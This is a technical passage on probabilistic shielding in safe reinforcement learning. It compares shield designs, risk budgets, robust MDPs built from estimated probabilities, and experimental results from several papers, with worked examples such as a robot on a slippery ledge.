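| Fatal door in both rooms | fatal | fatal | 1 |

When the agent chooses the fatal door in room 1, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in room 2, so one of the two guarantees fails whether the shield blocks the choice or allows it. If it blocks the choice, it interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal door only in room 1. If it allows the choice, it has to block the fatal door in room 2, because otherwise the policy in the last row would go unblocked, with a risk of 1. Blocking that door interferes with the policy that takes the fatal door only in room 2, which is also a safe policy.

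The argument extends to other thresholds. For a threshold of 0.1, suppose the agent reaches the coin toss with probability 0.2 and otherwise finishes safely. Its total risk is then at most 0.1 exactly when its risk from the coin toss onwards is at most 0.5. For thresholds above 0.5, a suitable unavoidable chance of an accident before the coin toss likewise makes the total risk meet the threshold exactly when the risk from the coin toss onwards is at most 0.5.

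A threshold of zero avoids the problem because a safe policy may not take a risk anywhere, so the shield can check each choice separately. With a positive threshold, whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much risk the agent would take on branches that this run did not follow. Heck and colleagues let their shields use the complete history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions, but the theorem still holds. A shield that could analyse the agent's whole policy would have the missing information, but much of the appeal of shields is that they don't require this analysis.

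### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can have both guarantees, so Heck and colleagues define one shield for each. Both shields keep a running total along the history and use an assumption for the unseen branches.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every other branch. It adds up how much each choice has raised the risk above the minimum:

incurred risk = the sum, over all steps k so far, of Pr(k) × (r(sₖ, dₖ) − m(sₖ)).

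Here dₖ is the agent's choice, possibly a random mixture of actions, in state sₖ, and Pr(k) is the probability of following this path up to sₖ. As in the previous section, m is the minimal risk in a state and r is the minimal risk after a choice, but now without a horizon. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk stays within a budget, which is the threshold minus the minimal risk at the start.

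The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on every other branch. Let M and R be the maximum risks that correspond to m and r. The shield adds up how far each choice has brought the risk below the maximum:

incurred safety = the sum, over all steps k so far, of Pr(k) × (M(sₖ) − R(sₖ, dₖ)).

It lets the agent take risks only when this total is at least the maximum risk at the start minus the threshold.

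Heck and colleagues work through an example with three steps and a risk threshold of 0.2. At each of the first two steps, the agent can play safe or gamble, which causes an accident with probability 0.1. The last step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1. An agent that never gambles therefore has a total risk of 0.1. One gamble raises the total to 0.19, which is still under the threshold, but two raise it to 0.271. At the first step, the agent gambles with probability 0.5.

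| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed behaviour after this choice | never gambles | always gambles |
| Total risk after this choice | 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305 |
| Running total | incurred risk 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045 | incurred safety 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405 |
| Requirement | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
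| Verdict | allowed | blocked |

At the second step, the optimistic shield can let the agent exceed the risk threshold. Suppose the agent now selects the gamble with probability 1. Under this shield, its incurred risk rises to 0.0855 if it gambled at the first step and to 0.09 if it did not. Both figures are below 0.1, so the shield allows the gamble on both branches, and the agent's total risk is 0.2305, above the threshold.

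The pessimistic shield has replaced the agent's first choice with playing safe, which gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the shield allows the second gamble, and the total risk is 0.19.

In the two-room model, the optimistic shield lets the agent open both fatal doors, and the pessimistic shield lets it open neither. The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, but its safety guarantee is weak, ensuring only that some safe policy could have made the choices it allows on any single run. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe, but it may block any choice that an unsafe policy could also have made. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating a policy as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to treating it as guilty until proven innocent.

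The relative rule with the factor δ lacks even the weak guarantees. Suppose the threshold is 0.2, δ is 0.5, and the agent makes a single choice. If the safest action has a risk of 0.2 and another has a risk of 0.3, the rule allows the second action, although its risk is above the threshold, because half of 0.3 is less than 0.2. If the risks are 0 and 0.2 instead, every policy is safe, but the rule blocks the riskier action.

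### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is stricter than necessary in the two-room model, because designers could safely leave one fatal door open if they decided in advance which one. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and would become unsafe if it left even one more policy unchanged.

A model can have many saturated shields. One lets the agent choose the fatal door only in room 1, and another only in room 2. Others divide the risk, letting the agent choose the fatal door with probability up to p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2. The total risk is at most 0.5 in every case, so there is no safety reason to prefer one of these shields. The best choice depends on the rewards behind the doors, which the shield's model leaves out.

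Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they work towards one step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. A program goes through a log of what the agent wanted to do after each past history. For each logged choice, it calculates the risk of the most dangerous policy the shield would allow if that choice were added. If the risk is within the threshold, the program adds the choice to those the shield allows.

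If the fatal door in room 1 comes first in the log of the two-room model, the program accepts it because the highest possible risk is then 0.5. It later refuses the fatal door in room 2, which would raise that risk to 1. If the entries come in the opposite order, the shield allows the fatal door in room 2 instead. A useless risky action early in the log can therefore use up the allowed risk and cause the program to refuse a more valuable one later.

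The same method also works online, without a log. The program updates the shield after each episode, which is one complete run of the task. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent attempts it and may allow it from the next episode onwards.

Updating the shield immediately would spare the agent the wait, but it would break the guarantee. Suppose both fatal doors are closed at the start of the first episode and the agent always tries to go through the fatal door. If the coin sends it to room 1, the program calculates that opening the fatal door there gives a risk of at most 0.5, and opens it. If the coin sends it to room 2, the program does the same there. Either updated shield would be safe on its own, but the agent goes through a fatal door however the coin lands, so its risk is 1. The 0.5 figure relies on the other fatal door staying closed, so the program has to choose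 which door to open before the coin toss.

The guarantee covers each episode separately, even with updates between episodes. With a threshold of 0.1, about 100 accidents over 1,000 training episodes would be consistent with the guarantee.

### How much the shields allowed in tests

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery maps. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. For each model, the team used three thresholds and tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices and an agent that acted at random. They measured permissiveness as the expected share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed in the first 50 steps.

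The comparison included an additive δ-shield, which limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimal risk instead of their ratio. The table shows the share of allowed choices for selected agents at a threshold of 0.2, with each agent's resulting risk in brackets. The "log" column is for a shield built from one million recorded steps. The classical shield reduced the risk to zero in every case.

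| Model and agent | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 2.0% | 73.5% (0.125) | 93.6% (0.125) | 96.8% (0.125) |
| Power management, greedy | 0.479 | 77.1% | about 100% (0.479) | 87.0% (0.062) | 90.8% (0.097) |
| Small drone map, greedy | 0.240 | 20.7% | about 100% (0.240) | 53.8% (0.160) | 65.6% (0.200) |
| Small drone map, timid | 0.014 | 55.4% | about 100% (0.014) | 81.0% (0.009) | 85.5% (0.011) |
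| Small drone map, random | 0.962 | 72.2% | 83.9% (0.052) | 72.2% (0.000) | 72.2% (0.000) |
| Large drone map, greedy | 0.912 | 16.0% | 91.5% (0.139) | 73.3% (0.197) | 74.3% (0.200) |

The greedy corridor agent has a risk of 0.125 without a shield, which is already safe at this threshold, so a shield does not need to block any of its choices. The classical shield blocked 98 per cent of them and the online shield about 6 per cent.

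On power management, the additive δ-shield allowed the greedy agent almost every choice, and the risk stayed at 0.479, more than twice the threshold. The result was the same at a threshold of 0.01, whereas the online shield reduced the risk to 0.010 and still allowed 79 per cent of the choices.

In the last three rows of the table, however, the additive δ-shield was more permissive than the new shields and also stayed within the threshold. The shield does not guarantee this outcome, and with the random agent on the large drone map and a threshold of 0.05, it let the risk rise to 0.101.

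A shield that distinguishes complete histories also learns slowly from an agent that rarely repeats itself. This probably explains why the new shields in the table allowed the random agent no more choices on the small drone map than the classical shield did. Heck and colleagues also built a memoryless version, which considers only the current state and, for agents that do not randomise, is essentially a permissive policy. It allowed the random agent 81.2 per cent of choices at a risk of 0.027. But it allowed the greedy agent on the same map only 23.9 per cent, compared with 65.6 per cent for the shield with memory, which can allow a risky choice after one route to a state and forbid it after another.

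The new shields also need more computation. On the small drone map with the greedy agent, the classical shield handled about 2,700 decisions a second and the online shield about 700. The online shield needed over 430 megabytes of extra memory, compared with less than 2 for the classical one. It also slowed down as episodes got longer, from 2,200 decisions a second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes. In most cases, the shields built from a log came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps.

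The agents in these tests followed fixed policies. An agent that is still learning changes its policy, so a shield built this way may already have allocated the permitted risk to actions that the agent would no longer choose.

### Letting the agent carry a risk budget

The difficulty in the two-room model would disappear if the agent had to commit itself before the coin toss. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this commitment into the model. They attach a number q to every state, which serves as a budget for the probability of an accident from then on. At the start, q equals the threshold p. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a new budget to each state that could come next, subject to two conditions:

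- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state's budget may be lower than the minimal risk from that state. In an unsafe state, the minimal risk is 1.

In the two-room model, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which lets it choose the fatal door only in room 1, or the other way round. It can also assign 0.5 to each room, which lets it choose the fatal door half the time in either room. Every safe policy corresponds to some assignment.

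In the task with actions A and B, the initial budget is 0.1. Taking B leads to an accident with probability 0.1, and the unsafe state needs a budget of 1, so B uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. This leaves no budget for the branch where the agent survives, and the agent must choose A from then on. With an initial budget of 0.15, the surviving branch would receive 0.05 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.056. The agent could then take B a second time with probability 0.56, for a total risk of 0.15.

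By the main theorem, any policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget has a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state. This follows from the two conditions. The average budget starts at p and cannot rise, and because an unsafe state has a budget of 1, the probability of having reached one cannot exceed the average budget. The theorem covers policies during training as well as after it.

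Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy in the enlarged model achieves as high a return as the best safe policy in the original one, provided the minimal risks are exact. In practice, a program computes upper bounds slightly above the exact values. As these bounds tighten, the return approaches the optimum if some policy has a risk strictly below p, an assumption known as Slater's condition.

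The risk-budget method is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent gives the shield more information than the theorem assumes. Heck and colleagues consider a shield that has only the agent's choices along one run. A risk budget also carries information about the branches that the run did not follow, because the agent has to divide the budget among them in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method and even includes a proof that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. It describes the shield's memory as a runtime monitor that takes an extra input from the agent. It also covers probabilities known only to lie in a set, which the next section discusses.

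The agent has to produce these budgets, so designers can't simply add the shield to a finished agent as they can with a post-shield. The budget also enlarges the state and action spaces, which may slow learning. The guarantee requires a finite model with known probabilities for everything that affects safety, and the lowest achievable risk at the start must not exceed p.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not require a model and limits the expected cost of a run instead of the probability of an accident. The program learns to estimate the lowest cost still achievable after each action, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. In the paper's small example, the best policy within the cost limit chooses between two actions with equal probability. A cost budget can limit how often the agent takes the higher-cost action, whereas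 a classical shield would forbid it.

For the version with a known model, the 2025 experiments combined the shield with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The tasks included controlling a data buffer, crossing a grid with bombs or lava, and playing a Pac-Man game with one ghost and more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The accepted risk was between 0.1 and 5 per cent.

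The shielded agent stayed within the safety limit throughout training. It learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on the lava grids, where unshielded PPO quickly settled on a direct route that was too risky. Constrained policy optimization and a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty, two standard methods that treat safety as a constraint during learning, appeared to learn the limit but earned less reward than the shielded agent in every task.

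### Limiting the run and each state at once

A budget for the whole run still allows the agent to enter a very dangerous state occasionally. In the two-room model, for instance, the agent may use its entire budget on room 1, where it faces certain death. Designers may also want to prevent this, for example so that a person can take over before the situation becomes hopeless.

Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, extend the method to rules that place one probability inside another. Their experiments use the rule

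P≥q [G P≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe]].

The inner part is true in a state if the agent, following its policy from there, has at least a 60 per cent chance of never reaching an unsafe state. The whole rule requires a probability of at least q that every state of the run meets this condition.

An unsafe state fails the inner condition, so with q = 0.9 the agent reaches an unsafe state in at most 10 per cent of runs. The rule is stricter than a 10 per cent limit on accidents, because the 10 per cent must also cover runs that pass through a state with a risk above 40 per cent but end without an accident.

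The agent now needs a separate number for each probability in the rule, and it assigns these numbers to the possible next states as before. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues again assume a known model. They prove that the resulting policy satisfies the rule and is optimal among all policies that do. They also prove that the guarantee holds during training. They ran the method with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 on a data buffer, a grid with bombs and two Pac-Man mazes, the larger of which has more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. They report only the rewards and rely on the proof for safety.

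## When the probabilities must be learned

The bounds on risk in the previous section assume that the designers know the probabilities in the model. In the ledge example, they must know that the robot has a 2 per cent chance of slipping in each of two cells. In practice they have to estimate that rate from a limited number of trials, so it is always somewhat wrong. Designers can allow for the error by giving the shield a range of probabilities and having it evaluate each action using the worst value in the range. The bounds then hold with high confidence, but the shield blocks more actions while data are scarce.

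### How an estimate can open an unsafe path

Suppose the robot's true probability of slipping is 3 per cent in each of the two cells. The total risk is then 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 per cent, so a shield with a threshold of 5 per cent should block the ledge. The designers test the surface 100 times and use the observed slip rate for both cells. They have a 42 per cent chance of seeing at most two slips, in which case the estimated total risk is at most 3.96 per cent and the shield allows the robot onto the ledge. They have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no slips at all, which would make the model's estimated risk zero.

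Overestimates don't make up for underestimates, because the agent looks for whatever the shield allows. If a map has ten such ledges and the designers test each one separately, the probability that the shield allows at least one of them is above 99 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observed the problem in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested agents on media streaming, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, and built some of the shields from observed frequencies alone, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, agents under these shields often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required probability of staying safe.

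### Planning for the worst probability in a set

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability, such as a slip probability between 1 and 3 per cent. A robust MDP is more general. For each state s and action a, it allows any set 𝒫(s, a) of probability distributions over next states.

Both models include the opponent from the worst-case model, but give it less power. The agent chooses an action, the opponent chooses a distribution from the set, and chance then determines the next state. If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the opponent can in effect choose the outcome, as in the worst-case model. The opponent has no choice when every interval is a single number, so the model is then an ordinary MDP.

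The minimal-risk recursion needs only one change, in the equation for the risk after an action:

r(s, a, h) = the largest value, over all distributions p in 𝒫(s, a), of the sum over s′ of p(s′) × m(s′, h − 1).

The other three equations stay the same. For intervals, the largest value is easy to find. The program first gives every next state its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each one up to its upper bound. Here is the calculation for a warehouse robot's action with three possible outcomes and a margin of 0.05 around each estimate:

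| Next state | Risk from there | Estimate | Interval | Worst distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Aisle | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Open floor | 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 to assign. The worst case assigns 0.10 of this to collision and the other 0.05 to the aisle. The action's estimated risk is 0.08, but its worst-case risk is 0.13, so a threshold of 0.1 now blocks it.

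The guarantee holds if the true probabilities lie in the set. The opponent could then have picked them, so the worst-case risk is never lower than the true risk.

### The ledge with measured slip rates

To choose the intervals, designers can use Hoeffding's inequality. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put a margin of

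η = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n )

on either side of each estimate, where n is the number of observations and δ is the accepted probability that the interval misses the true value. Suppose the designers of the ledge robot observe a slip rate of exactly 2 per cent in each cell and want 95 per cent confidence per cell, so δ = 0.05:

| Trials per cell | Upper bound per cell | Worst-case total risk | Verdict at a 5% threshold |
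|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 12.2% | blocked |
| 10,000 | 3.4% | 6.6% | blocked |
| 100,000 | 2.4% | 4.8% | allowed |

The shield allows the agent onto the ledge after about 65,000 trials per cell. It is strict at first because data are scarce and becomes less strict as data accumulate, whereas a worst-case shield would block the ledge however many trials the designers ran.

Much of this data is needed because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for probabilities close to 0 or 1. Hamel-De le Court's team uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are computed directly from the binomial distribution. With 20 slips in 1,000 trials, the total risk is then at most 6.0 per cent, and the shield still blocks the ledge. With 200 slips in 10,000 trials, the bound falls to 4.5 per cent and the shield allows the ledge.

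At 95 per cent confidence per cell, the two intervals are both correct with a probability of at least 90 per cent. To get 95 per cent confidence overall, the designers can divide the 5 per cent chance of error between the cells, which barely changes the result. A model with 10,000 transitions needs a much smaller δ for each one. Keeping every estimate within 0.01 then takes about 64,500 observations of each action in each state, compared with 18,400 for a single probability. The number per action grows slowly with the size of the model, but the total is large because the model has so many actions to observe.

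The threshold limits the probability that the robot has an accident during a run, given that the intervals are correct, while the confidence level is the probability that the data produce correct intervals. If the intervals are wrong, the limit may fail for every run under that shield. With 95 per cent confidence and a 5 per cent limit on the run, the overall probability of an accident is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75 per cent.

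### Data gathered before training

Hamel-De le Court's team assumes a simulator that can try every action in every state. A program samples the transitions, builds the robust MDP and computes the shield before the agent starts to learn. The shield uses the risk budgets from the previous section, but the first condition is stricter because the average of the new budgets must stay within the current budget for every distribution in the set. If the set contains the true probabilities, the agent's risk over the whole run stays within the limit.

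If nobody knows which transitions exist, no number of samples can prove that one is impossible, so designers have to assume a minimum probability for any real transition. Suppose this minimum is 1 per cent and an action has led to the same next state in all 368 observations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that transition's probability then has a lower bound above 99 per cent. At that confidence level, a second outcome is ruled out because its probability would be below the minimum. If the real minimum is lower than assumed, the shield may fail to block a dangerous action.

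In the tests, some small samples yielded no shield. On a slippery version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that even the safest policy exceeded the accepted risk in the worst case. In every test with a robust shield, the agent met the safety requirement, and its reward rose towards that of an agent with a perfect model as the sample size increased. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues evaluated each policy on only 15 episodes and repeated each experiment with three random seeds, so the main evidence for safety is the proof.

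Galesloot's team works on offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no simulator and learns from a log of an older policy's behaviour instead of by acting itself. A common algorithm for this setting improves on the older policy where the log contains enough data and copies that policy where it doesn't. This is dangerous if the older policy took risks in situations the log hardly covers. The shield therefore also corrects the older policy, removing each blocked action and dividing its probability equally among the allowed ones. The designers must know which transitions exist, which states are unsafe and which states the agent should reach.

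The team repeated each experiment 1,000 times. On a Pac-Man task with 118,000 states, the ten worst shielded runs had a better average than the full set of unshielded runs at every log size. On Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it, agents shielded using small logs almost always avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Larger logs allowed the agent to reach it.

In some tasks, the corrected version of the older policy did worse as the log grew, because narrower intervals brought more risky actions under the fixed threshold. With little data, the shield had been stricter than the threshold required, which had helped the older policy. A designer who likes the results of a shield built on little data may need to lower the threshold as the log grows.

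### The cost of collecting the data

Estimating the probability of a dangerous event usually requires letting the event happen. At a slip rate of 2 per cent, running 100,000 trials in each cell of the ledge leads to about 4,000 falls in total. Even the 10,000 trials per cell needed with Clopper-Pearson intervals lead to about 400. A simulator avoids these falls, but the intervals then describe the simulator, and the guarantee applies to the real robot only if the two have the same probabilities. Using a log avoids new falls, but the log covers only the actions the older policy took.

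Brorholt and colleagues raise this objection to gathering all the data first, and instead let the shield learn along with the agent. Their program starts with only a list of possible transitions. It counts outcomes while the agent acts, and recomputes the intervals and the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first the intervals are so wide that hardly any action passes the 5 per cent threshold, and the shield falls back on the actions with the lowest computed risk.

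The agent can get stuck because the shield treats an untried action like one known to be dangerous. A robot with such a shield would keep to the safe path, so it would never collect the data that could lead the shield to allow the ledge. To avoid this, the team lets the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5 per cent of steps, the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When the team restricted this choice to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying new ones and, in two of the five environments, missed better routes.

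Another remedy is an optimistic shield, which uses the most favourable probabilities in each interval. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic shield allows it. The optimistic shield lets the agent gather data sooner, but it provides less protection where the probabilities are least certain.

Recomputing the shield more often did not reliably help. In an environment where an ant has to walk around a predator, updates every 250 episodes led to final policies that were unsafe in 9.7 per cent of runs and had an average reward of −10.7. With updates every 1,000 episodes, 4.5 per cent of runs were unsafe and the average reward was 5.3. In the gravity-well environment, updates every 250 episodes led to no unsafe runs but a reward of −2.3, while updates every 2,000 episodes led to 8.2 per cent unsafe runs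 and a reward of 12.9.

In the aircraft environment, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3 per cent of runs, despite a robust shield with a 5 per cent threshold. The probability intervals were narrow for states the agent visited often and wide for the rest, so a mediocre but familiar route looked safer than a better one the agent had hardly tried. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route. The default method for updating the intervals also has no statistical guarantee, although it learns quickly.

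*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) builds its model without assuming even a list of possible transitions. It arranges the agent's recorded runs in a tree, then merges branches with statistically similar continuations to produce a small MDP. Actions without data count as harmless during training, since blocking them would prevent exploration, but as violations in the final shield.

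The agent starts without a shield and has to fall into pits before the program can learn where they are, so the method can reduce accidents later in training but doesn't limit how many happen overall. In the larger zigzag mazes, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took roughly twice as long. In the two largest, the unshielded agents still failed to reach it consistently after 30,000 episodes. The shield made almost no difference in the smallest zigzag mazes, or in another type of maze where the pits lay further from the best route.

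### Continuous states and camera images

Confidence intervals account for chance variation in the data but not for the error caused by merging different situations in the model. In the Pac-Man example with zones, the model averaged approach rates of 90 and 50 per cent into a single rate of 70 per cent. With more data, the interval would narrow around 70 per cent and exclude both true values.

Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, avoid this by making each interval cover every real state in a cell. They study systems with continuous states, such as spacecraft, whose laws of motion nobody has written down. The construction has three steps:

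1. A program learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action. It uses deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a statistical method that supplies an error bound for each prediction.
2. The program divides the state space into cells. For each cell and action, it calculates the region where the system could land from anywhere in the cell, allowing for random disturbances and prediction errors.
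3. If that region lies entirely inside another cell, it adds to the lower bound for that transition. If the region merely overlaps the cell, it adds only to the upper bound.

Reed and Lahijanian prove that the resulting limit on risk holds for the real system, assuming that random disturbances have a maximum size and that the laws of motion are smooth, with a known bound on how irregular they can be. The shield is also strict in that it applies the limit from each state onwards, so it would close both fatal doors in the two-room model.

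Reed and Lahijanian's largest test was a simulated satellite with 35 possible actions, six state variables and 125,000 data points per mode of operation. Building an interval MDP with 51,450 states took 17 hours, and computing the shield took under five minutes. The rule required the risk of having too little power or excessive wheel speeds to stay below 5 per cent over the next two one-minute steps. The program could guarantee this from 59.6 per cent of the states. In 1,000 simulations of ten orbits with randomly chosen actions, every satellite survived with a shield and failed without one. But when they changed the rule to "remain safe for all time", the program found no safe action in any state. They think the likely cause is their choice of state variables, which leaves out, for example, the direction of the wheel speeds, and suggest that adding variables could help.

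A grid of cells is not feasible for an agent that observes its environment through a camera. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) uses a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short description and predicts how that description will change. Before each action, the program simulates many short futures under the agent's current policy. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

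Suppose the designers want the estimated risk over 20 steps to be within 0.1 of the true value, with 95 per cent confidence. By Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, 738 simulated futures are enough, but only if the world model's predictions are close to reality in every state. Here, that means a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of no more than 0.0000125. A world model that put a 2 per cent slip rate at 2.1 per cent would have twice that divergence. Such an error would change the 20-step risk by little more than one percentage point, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be. They call the assumption "quite strong" and note that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space.

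They tested three versions of the method on simulated robots that drive to a goal past hazards. On the simplest task, the three versions caused between 9,354 and 13,937 violations in a million frames of training, compared with 24,996 for a similar agent that learned from penalties instead of a shield, and they earned slightly less reward. On the two other tasks, the method also cut violations by roughly half, with a larger loss of reward. Even with the shield, training involved thousands of violations, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

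### Models that include the agent

The models so far describe the environment and leave the agent's choices open. When the agent is a large language model that carries out tasks, it may be easier to observe the agent and its surroundings together. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, an MDP without actions. Each state consists of yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long.

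The program counts transitions in recorded runs and adds one to the count of every transition that the designers consider possible. If the robot has left a state ten times and there are five possible next states, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/15. This keeps unseen dangers in the model, but the figure depends on the added count as much as on the evidence. During operation, a monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

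In simulated household tasks, the agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024:

| Response to a predicted risk | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the same threshold, warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it did, but left more than five times as many unsafe runs.

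Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a driving system without a language model. With θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, although in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. With θ = 0.7, the warning in that scenario came 15 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised a false alarm in every safe scenario.

The team learned each chain from 30 runs. By their analysis, a full statistical guarantee for the household tasks would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, so the results are evidence that the method is useful, but they come with no formal bound. Unlike the MDP behind a shield, each chain describes one agent's behavior, so replacing the language model or changing its instructions can invalidate the probabilities even if the house stays the same. Such a chain is a poor basis for shielding a reinforcement-learning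 agent, because the agent's policy changes throughout training.

### Which guarantees hold during training

The methods that bound risk throughout training need suitable data before training starts. This spares the learning agent the danger of collecting those data, but whoever does collect them faces it instead, unless the data come from a simulator. Methods that collect data as the agent learns cannot bound risk from the first episode onward.

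| Method | During the agent's training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, robust MDP from a simulator | limit on the risk of each run, with the chosen confidence | the same |
| Reed and Lahijanian, interval MDP of a continuous system | limit on risk from every state the program has verified | the same |
| Galesloot and colleagues, interval MDP from a log | the agent does not act | limit on the minimal risk after each decision, with the chosen confidence |
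| Brorholt and colleagues, intervals updated during training | none | limit on the minimal risk after each decision, only with Hoeffding intervals and if some action meets the threshold |
| Tappler and colleagues, MDP learned from recorded runs | none | none for the real environment |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, neural world model | none until the world model is accurate enough | depends on the accuracy of the world model |

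A limit on each decision still allows risks to add up over a run, as the previous section showed. More data narrows the intervals but does not prevent this accumulation.

### When the environment changes

Hoeffding's inequality and Clopper-Pearson intervals both assume that every trial has the same probabilities. Suppose frost doubles the slip rate to 4 per cent after the designers have tested the ledge 100,000 times. The true risk of the short path rises to 7.8 per cent, well above the threshold. The interval for the slip rate, computed from the earlier tests, still ends at 2.4 per cent and is too narrow to include the new rate.

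New data correct the error slowly because the old data outweigh them. After 4,000 icy trials in each cell, 160 of which end in a fall, the combined slip rate is only 2.08 per cent. The computed worst-case risk is 4.9 per cent, so the shield still lets the agent use the ledge.

The designers could use only the latest 10,000 trials. The shield would then react sooner, but the intervals could never become narrower than 10,000 trials permit. Hoeffding's inequality would keep the ledge closed even in good weather, because the worst-case risk would remain at 6.6 per cent, but Clopper-Pearson intervals could allow it to open.

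Robust MDPs can also cover some changes in advance. In the version that Hamel-De le Court's team uses, the opponent may choose a different distribution each time the agent returns to a state, so the guarantee holds even if the slip rate varies from day to day within the interval. If the designers know from the properties of the floor that the rate lies between 1 and 2.5 per cent in any weather they expect, they can use that range as the interval. The worst-case total is then 4.9 per cent, and the robot may use the ledge on both wet and dry days. A confidence interval from dry-weather trials cannot justify such a range, so the designers need tests in different conditions or knowledge of the physics. They also need to detect when the rate leaves the range, which a later section covers.

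## How the monitor changes the policy the agent learns

A learning agent improves its policy using the actions it takes and the rewards that follow. A shield changes both by blocking some actions and possibly replacing others. The shield's environment model therefore determines which policies the agent can learn, and often how quickly it finds a good one. Training under a shield can also make the agent depend on it, so that the learned policy is dangerous without it.

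### Learning in the shielded environment

To the agent, a fixed shield is part of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues make this precise by combining the shield and the MDP into a larger MDP, in which each state pairs an environment state with a shield state. A pre-shield removes actions from some states of the larger MDP. A post-shield leaves all the actions available but gives each disallowed action the same effect as its replacement. For example, when the water tank is at 3 litres, choosing "close the valve" has the same effect as choosing "keep the valve open".

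Since the product is an ordinary MDP, any learning algorithm that provably converges on MDPs also converges under the shield. It converges to the best policy in the product, which may be worse than the best policy in the original environment. In the ledge example, the agent learns the safe path under the worst-case shield and the short path under a 5 per cent threshold.

An agent will take the risks that a probabilistic shield permits whenever doing so increases its expected reward. If the designers want it to take risks sparingly, they can keep a penalty for accidents in the reward.

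The convergence argument holds only if the shield stays the same throughout training. A post-shield may still choose replacement actions at random, as long as their probabilities stay fixed. Iterative weakening breaks this condition because it makes the shield more lenient when the agent stops making progress. The shields that Brorholt and colleagues recompute as data come in also break it. Their agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward for every action in every state. After each shield update, the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate among those now allowed, but a convergence proof could cover only the training after the last update.

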